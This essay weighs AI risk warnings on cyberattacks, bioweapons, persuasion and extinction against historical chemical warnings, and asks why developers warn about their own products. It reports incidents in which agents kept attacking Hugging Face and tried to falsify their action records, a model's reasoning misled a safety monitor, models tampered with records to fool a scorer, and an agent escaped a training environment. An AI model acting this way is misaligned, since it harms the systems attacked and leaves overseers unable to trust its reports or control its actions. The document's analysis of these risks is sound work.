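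Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also doubts that the ability to persuade will easily turn into influence, and Tadepalli found no evidence that it has done so outside experiments. Tadepalli's finding is weaker evidence than the field experiment, because a successful covert campaign would be hard to notice. The experiment covered one policy and eight weeks, so researchers should repeat it on other topics and with people who treat a chatbot as a friend. For now, the warning about covert persuasion looks much exaggerated. The warning about open persuasion is better founded, though such persuasion depends on people choosing to listen.

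### Human extinction

The incidents of 2026 are mainly relevant to the first step in the extinction argument, which is that developers will fail to give a very capable AI the goals they intended.

These incidents show that developers can't yet reliably make capable models behave as intended. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, but the agents kept going even though they recognised that it was wrong. They also worked together in ways few people had seen before. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Many looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. At Anthropic, Mythos 5's written reasoning misled an automatic monitor into accepting that the model was in a simulation.

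Nobody has shown that a model has lasting goals of its own. Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to escape oversight. Wijk and colleagues found that when agents reasoned about tampering with their records, the aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. In both cases the models went too far to pass a test. That is alarming in a program that can hack, but it is very different from having a goal of replacing humanity. Nor has anyone shown that an AI with that goal could achieve it.

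A sceptic might compare the impossible tasks to the huge doses in the saccharin experiments, which produced tumours by a process that ordinary doses don't trigger. Someone who fears extinction might answer that real work is full of impossible tasks, and that a more capable model with the same faults would do more damage. The second argument is better about hacking, but neither is evidence of whether a much more capable model would have the same faults.

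Some evidence suggests that training can reduce such harmful actions. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. But the newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that the exercise was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what they would do in a real situation. Anthropic also admits that its checks before release did not reveal how serious the problem was.

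The extinction warning can't be scored as vindicated or as a false alarm, because nobody has built the kind of system it is about. It would become much more credible if a model kept pursuing a hidden goal from one task to the next and resisted when its developers tried to switch it off. Years of experience with systems far more capable than people, without any sign of such behaviour, would make it much less credible. Without such evidence, anyone who puts a precise number on the risk is mostly reporting a judgement about the missing steps.

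### Source, mechanism and recall

The table applies three of the features that people have used to judge chemical warnings.

| Warning | Who gives it | State of the mechanism | Could people undo the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | Government agencies, researchers, developers | Observed from start to finish | Often, at a cost |
| Biological weapons | Researchers, developers | Partly tested, on beginners | No, if many people die |
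| Covert persuasion | Researchers, developers | Tested, and weak | Mostly |
| Extinction | Researchers, developers | Most steps untested | No |

The source of a warning hardly helps to distinguish the four AI warnings. Mazur found that chemical warnings from scientists doing ordinary research were true more often than others, but respected researchers have given all four AI warnings, including the one about persuasion that now looks exaggerated. It helps more to ask who collected the evidence. The AI Security Institute ran its own tests of hacking. For the attack on Hugging Face, the outside investigators depended on OpenAI for nearly everything they saw. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and Fortune notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded related incidents before and after. The investigators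 say that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Even so, Kehoe's decades of control over lead research are a good reason to want someone other than the manufacturer to choose the questions.

The warnings differ much more in how well their mechanisms are established. Researchers have watched models carry out every step of a computer break-in, while the extinction argument depends on steps that nobody has observed. As with thalidomide, an unproven mechanism isn't evidence of safety. But thousands of injured children showed that thalidomide was harmful, and the extinction argument has no comparable evidence.

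Whether people can recall a product affects how much harm a mistake would do, but not how likely the warning is to be true. A developer can't take back weights it has published, and users can usually remove the model's safeguards. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that models with published weights were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models at hacking, and it has since found a narrower gap. It cautions that this doesn't predict whether they will match the leading models' latest gains. If they do, and the delay is similar to the gap found in 2025, then within about a year anyone could download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra.

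Unlike a PCB molecule in the sea, which stays just as toxic, a published model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as people repair them. Biological vulnerabilities can't be repaired as quickly, so publishing a model that could help someone exploit them is riskier. It therefore makes sense to test whether a model can help with weapons before publishing its weights, because the developer can't withdraw them afterward.

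### Why developers warn about their own products

The makers of leaded petrol and PFAS told the public that their products were safe, but AI developers often say the opposite about theirs. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for hacking. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The AI Security Institute's later results are consistent with that warning.

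The simplest explanation is candour, and some of the disclosures support it. Anthropic retracted an explanation that had made its models look better, published the full record of the worst case, and gave METR wide access for a separate investigation. A company that only wanted to look powerful would have had little reason to reveal that its model reasoned its way to dismissing the evidence. But outsiders had been hacked and were likely to ask questions, so staying silent was also risky.

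Others think the warnings are advertising, because a model that can break into companies must be clever. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes the analyst Chirag Mehta's mocking version of Anthropic's July announcement: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." This criticism fits the July announcement better than the September report, which emphasizes recklessness and failed checks. But the September report also says that newer models behave better, which is useful to a company that sells them.

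A company may also warn about AI so that it can help write the rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

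All three motives could lie behind this proposal. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment. If so, it has already given something up because of its concern. By proposing limits, OpenAI also signals to customers and investors that superintelligence is close enough to need them. And it suggests its own measure, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't.

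A shared limit could restrain OpenAI's rivals as much as OpenAI, and a company in the lead might welcome that. But a developer that sincerely feared an accident would also want its rivals to slow down, since slowing down alone might only let them overtake it. A developer's wish for common rules is therefore weak evidence of either sincerity or self-interest.

Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, argues that discussing the opinions and character of company heads distracts from regulating their companies. The complaint is fair, because Altman's sincerity doesn't affect what GPT-6.2 Astra can do to a network. A general warning is also weak evidence if a company might give it whether or not the danger was real. Suppose developers would give such a warning 80 percent of the time if a danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not. Hearing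 the warning should then raise the estimated probability of the danger from 10 percent to only about 13 percent.

Detailed admissions that outsiders can check deserve far more weight, and so do promises that would cost the company money. DuPont made such a promise when it agreed to stop making CFCs, because it was giving up a product it already sold. Altman and Brockman have not yet named a limit that would stop OpenAI from releasing anything.
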